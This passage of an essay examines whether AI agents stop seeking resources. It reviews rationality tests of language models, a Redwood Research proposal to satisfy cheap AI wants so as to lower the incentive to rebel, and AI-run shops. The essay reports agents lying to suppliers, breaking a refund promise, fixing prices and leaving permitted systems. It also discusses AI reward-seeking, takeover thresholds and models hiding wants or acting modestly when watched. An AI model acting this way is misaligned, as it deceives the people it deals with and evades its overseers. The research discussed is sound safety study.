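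The market would penalize the smallest errors too lightly to stop them from spreading. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that a machine that builds ε (epsilon) extra copies loses 20 × ε² copies because the market partly detects the error and lowers the machine's price. If ε is 0.1, the machine gains 0.1 copies and loses 0.2, so machines like it become rarer. If ε is 0.01, it gains 0.01 and loses 0.002, so they become more common. Better monitoring would raise the 20, but a small enough error would always spread.

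The model assumes that machines install their own software and that people can't correct it. A firm that erased each new machine and installed a tested original copy of the software would stop errors from accumulating, however well the faulty copies reproduced. Companies can already do this with ordinary software. It would be harder if AI systems trained their successors, which Ely and Szentes note some already help to do. There might be no tested original to restore, and people checking each new system would need a way to detect very small changes in what it favours.

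## What tests of current AI systems show

Researchers can give language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same budget tests as Dutch savers and Chinese shoppers, and can also put them in charge of a shop. Most of these tests measure consistency or business skill, and provide much less evidence about whether a model ever stops seeking more.

### Models as shoppers

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. The model did a task much like the Dutch one, dividing 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

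The average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, higher than the average for 347 Americans who did the same tasks. Simulated shoppers who chose at random almost always violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck.

But the scores depended on how the researchers presented the choices. In the main version, they stated how many units of a good one point would buy. When they instead stated how many points one unit cost, the model's score for sharing money with a stranger fell from 0.997 to 0.698, although the budgets were the same. When the model had to pick from 11 listed options, its score for meat and tomatoes fell from 0.999 to 0.780. People's scores fell by less. An agent with a settled ranking of meat and tomatoes would choose the same way however the prices were worded. Chen and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar formats the model fell back on phrases common in its training text,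 such as a 50-50 split.

Larger models have since become less fragile. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rerun of the versions about investments and strangers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both, and listing the options barely changed their scores. Two much smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, still became less consistent when they had to pick from a list. When the researchers put all 25 decisions into one message, Qwen's score for investments fell from 0.980 to 0.739.

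Like the Dutch experiment, these tests couldn't detect satiation. In the 2025 version, the researchers discarded any answer whose points didn't add up to 100, so a model couldn't show satiation by allocating only 40 points.

### Equally consistent, differently greedy

The 2025 study also had the models play a game with 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb. The player decides how many boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses all of it if the bomb is among them. On average, opening 50 boxes earns the most, and opening 30 earns 16% less but is much safer.

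DeepSeek-V3 consistently opened 50 boxes, while GPT-4o was more cautious than the average person. Both models had almost perfect consistency scores on the budget tests, so those scores would not have predicted which model would take more risk for a larger gain.

The tests don't restrict a model's goals, and Andrews warns that the beliefs and utility function of a perfectly coherent model "could be terrible". He cites a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals.

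It is also unclear whose preferences the tests measure. Andrews reports that Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, found much lower consistency after assigning a model a role such as economist or biotechnology expert. But in the 2025 rerun, none of the 14 personas tested, which included several occupations, had a significant effect on consistency in any of the four models. The two studies used different prompts and models, so they don't settle when roles matter. Andrews suggests keeping one role throughout a test, since a model that plays an economist and then a biologist may have no reason to choose the same way in both roles.

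### Told to want money

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four of the conditions that Gustafsson lists for expected utility. To test completeness, they asked a model to choose between, for example, $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order of the options and counted a changed choice as a failure. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of the $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent agent switches to the gamble and doesn't switch back.

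Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the conditions more often than models that answered immediately. In the tests of continuity and independence, however, the models were instructed to maximize their monetary gain. Passing those tests shows that a model can consistently follow that instruction, but not that it wants money.

When Tak and colleagues gave reasoning models no goal, the models still tended to choose the option that paid the most on average. For a small model called Qwen3, the estimated utility of money was close to a straight line, so each extra dollar was worth about as much as the last, as it is to a profit-maximizing firm. But the sure payment in the main gambling test was never more than $100, so an agent that placed no value on money beyond a million dollars could give the same answers.

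Qwen3's written reasoning also gives reason to doubt that its answers express wants. Offered $20 or $30, the model wrote that it had no personal preferences and couldn't receive money. It then considered whether the user expected it to pick the larger sum, concluded that "Indifferent" was probably correct, and answered $30. The model had looked like the profit-maximizing firm, but when the researchers added a short instruction to act mildly afraid, it never gambled.

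Tests of values also give mixed results. Mazeika and colleagues inferred models' values from forced choices between statements. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the details of such choices and concluded that earlier researchers may have overstated how coherent the values were. They too found that models given time to reason were less incoherent.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) covers five models, each of which made 12 sets of choices between moral principles. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking of the principles. The model followed its ranking decisively, making the same choice at least nine times out of ten, in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 did best. Its choices fit a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and did so decisively in 6.

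Further training doesn't always make models more consistent. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models for circular preferences. It found a few, all in versions that the developer had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and none in the original versions. However, the sample is small and the models are old.

### Taking bets against a model

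A trader can exploit inconsistent beliefs as well as inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a stock falling by less than its usual daily amount, a 38.33% chance to it rising by less than that amount, and an 81.67% chance to one or the other. The last number should be the sum of the other two, 78.33%.

A bettor can buy two bets from the model, one on the small fall and one on the small rise, for 78.33 cents in total. Each pays a dollar if it wins. He then sells the model a single bet that pays a dollar if either move happens, for 81.67 cents. If the stock makes either small move, he receives a dollar and pays a dollar. If it doesn't, none of the bets pays out. Either way he keeps about 3.3 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

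In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against each of 15 models. They asked each model for probabilities about a stock's next-day return, with each question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, would have lost about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, about 20 cents. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the losses ten times as large.

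The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

Andrews also describes a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models. They fixed the weaknesses by correcting the models' answers afterwards. Omohundro expected agents to repair themselves to avoid such losses, but here people made the repairs, and the models had nothing to lose because the bets were hypothetical.

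Developers may soon routinely train models to be coherent. Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training by the amount a bettor could win from it, or by how far its critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) falls below 1. The method doesn't require people to judge which answers are good, so a developer could apply it to millions of invented choices. A model could become very coherent this way without developing a preference for any resource, because the pressure to be consistent would come from its developer.

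However, a careless version of the method might train a model to prefer more. If a developer counted unspent money as part of the budget, as in the test that gave the consumer with the bliss point a score of 0.35, the model could avoid the penalty only by spending everything. Andrews's definition of income prevents this.

### Giving an AI enough

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, proposes that if some AI systems have wants that take few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy them. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have the wrong goals. The essay compares such wants to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to give everyone an honest way to get food.

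The main example is an AI that wants high scores from its training process. It might cheat on its work to get them, or eventually take control of the scoring. If it doesn't care what happens to the model afterwards, its developers can easily give it the top score. They would do so after every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

The difficulty is finding out how much is enough. The essay suggests offering the AI a choice on a real task:

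- a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise some neutral outcome, such as no payment

Developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. At that point the payment is worth 99% as much to the AI as the best cheap thing they could offer. They repeat this for different kinds of task and pay the AI accordingly once it is in use.

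An AI whose wants all take few resources to satisfy should then rebel only if its chance of success is greater than 99% times its confidence that the developers will keep satisfying them. If it is 90% confident, the threshold is about 89%. A want that takes many resources to satisfy lowers this threshold. For example, suppose the developers of the two-want agent from the earlier sections reliably give it 9.9 of the 10 units it can use for its satiable want. If its second want had the stronger weight of 1, it would rebel for 1,000 units with only a 59% chance of success.

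The proposal therefore excludes an AI's desires to cause harm directly or to influence the version of itself that does important work. It also excludes desires for things far away or far in the future, which developers can't reliably provide. Finally, it excludes desires for things that are easy to provide, such as a high score, if the AI wants them only because they would help it gain power later.

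If a model wants something that covers all tasks at once, such as for the developer to store it permanently, the problem is with the method rather than the payment, because developers can't honestly offer to store the model in one experiment and not in the next.

Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants could be harmful. If 90% of its motivation came from these wants and 10% from a desire for power, satisfying them would leave the desire for power to direct nearly everything it did, although it would still fear losing what it had been given. An AI might also become lazy, or learn during further training to be dissatisfied with what had once been enough. The author doesn't expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people.

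One test offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, using a question about the Stamp Act. The guaranteed payment was a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and the gamble was a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing the model wanted most. Claude mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it chose the donation, but the guaranteed payment in that attempt had mistakenly been made at least as good as the gamble. In the other attempt it refused both options. The money was donated anyway.

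This trial provides almost no evidence about satiation. The method is more promising because it measures how much risk an agent would take to get more than it has, which the consistency tests don't measure. Its weakness is that an AI with wants that take many resources to satisfy has a reason to hide them.

### AI shopkeepers

In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended below $500. In one run it treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

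A later version of the simulation covers a year and instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its final bank balance. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was ending the year with about $8,000 on average, far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs had estimated a good player could make, even though its goal had no upper limit. The model promised a refund that it never paid, lied to suppliers, and, in a version with several machines, agreed on prices with competing agents.

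In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. They instructed it to make a profit, but the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

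The shop did better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models ran it with better tools, it opened in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. An AI chief executive was meant to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the AI shopkeeper to give away its stock, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

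These shops stayed small because the models were poor at business and the people in charge had limited the setting. None of the results suggests that a model stopped because it had earned enough. The discounts came closest to that, since the shopkeeper gave up profit voluntarily, but it did so whenever customers pressed it. It seems to have had conflicting goals of earning money and pleasing people, like a firm whose manager doesn't quite share its owners' goal. The shopkeeper would be more expansive if that conflict were resolved in favour of profit, and less so if it were resolved in favour of customers.

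The simulated lies also show that an agent may go further than its employer intended even when it manages very little. In 2026, several AI agents working on limited tasks went outside the systems they had permission to use, so limiting an agent's task does not necessarily limit the methods it uses.

### An experiment on having enough

A better test would separately vary how much an agent already has and what it must give up to get more. Suppose a model has a task that needs ten search credits. It starts with none, ten or a thousand, and it can earn up to 500 more by doing side jobs, each of which takes time from the main task and slightly lowers the model's final score. The researchers don't tell it to maximize anything, and they record how many credits it earns.

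The table shows what three coherent agents would do: one that wants only ten credits, the two-want agent, and one that behaves like the firm and values every credit at 0.001.

| Starting credits | Cost of each extra credit, in utility | Wants only ten | Wants ten, then a little more | Values every credit equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10 | 109 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0 | 99 | 500 |
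| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

If a model kept earning credits however rich it was, until the cost rose, it would resemble the firm. If it earned fewer as it became richer, it might be satiated, or it might resemble the two-want agent, which earns nothing when it has 1,000 credits and each extra one costs 0.0001. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to keep the model rich and cut the cost a hundredfold. A satiated agent would still earn nothing, while the two-want agent would start earning again.

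The cost should never be zero, because a satiated agent doesn't mind taking free credits, so its choice would reveal nothing. The credits also have to be useful in the task, unlike the dollars that Qwen3 knew it couldn't receive. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different wording, since Chen and colleagues found that changing how prices were written could change the results. The test should also compare a single task with an endless series of tasks, because an agent that expects more work has a reason to save, as the consumer did when she planned for future meals.

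A further version could replace the cost with a risk, such as a 1% chance of losing every credit, or with a rule against taking credits from another user's account. Obeying that rule when it has no credits of its own would show that the agent has a scruple about taking them, since an agent that obeys only when it has plenty may just not want more.

Even a clear result would apply only to the amounts offered in the test. A model that passed at one scale could fail at a larger one, like the two-want agent whose scruple stopped restraining it at about 22,000 units. A capable model might also recognize the test and behave modestly because it expects people to be watching.
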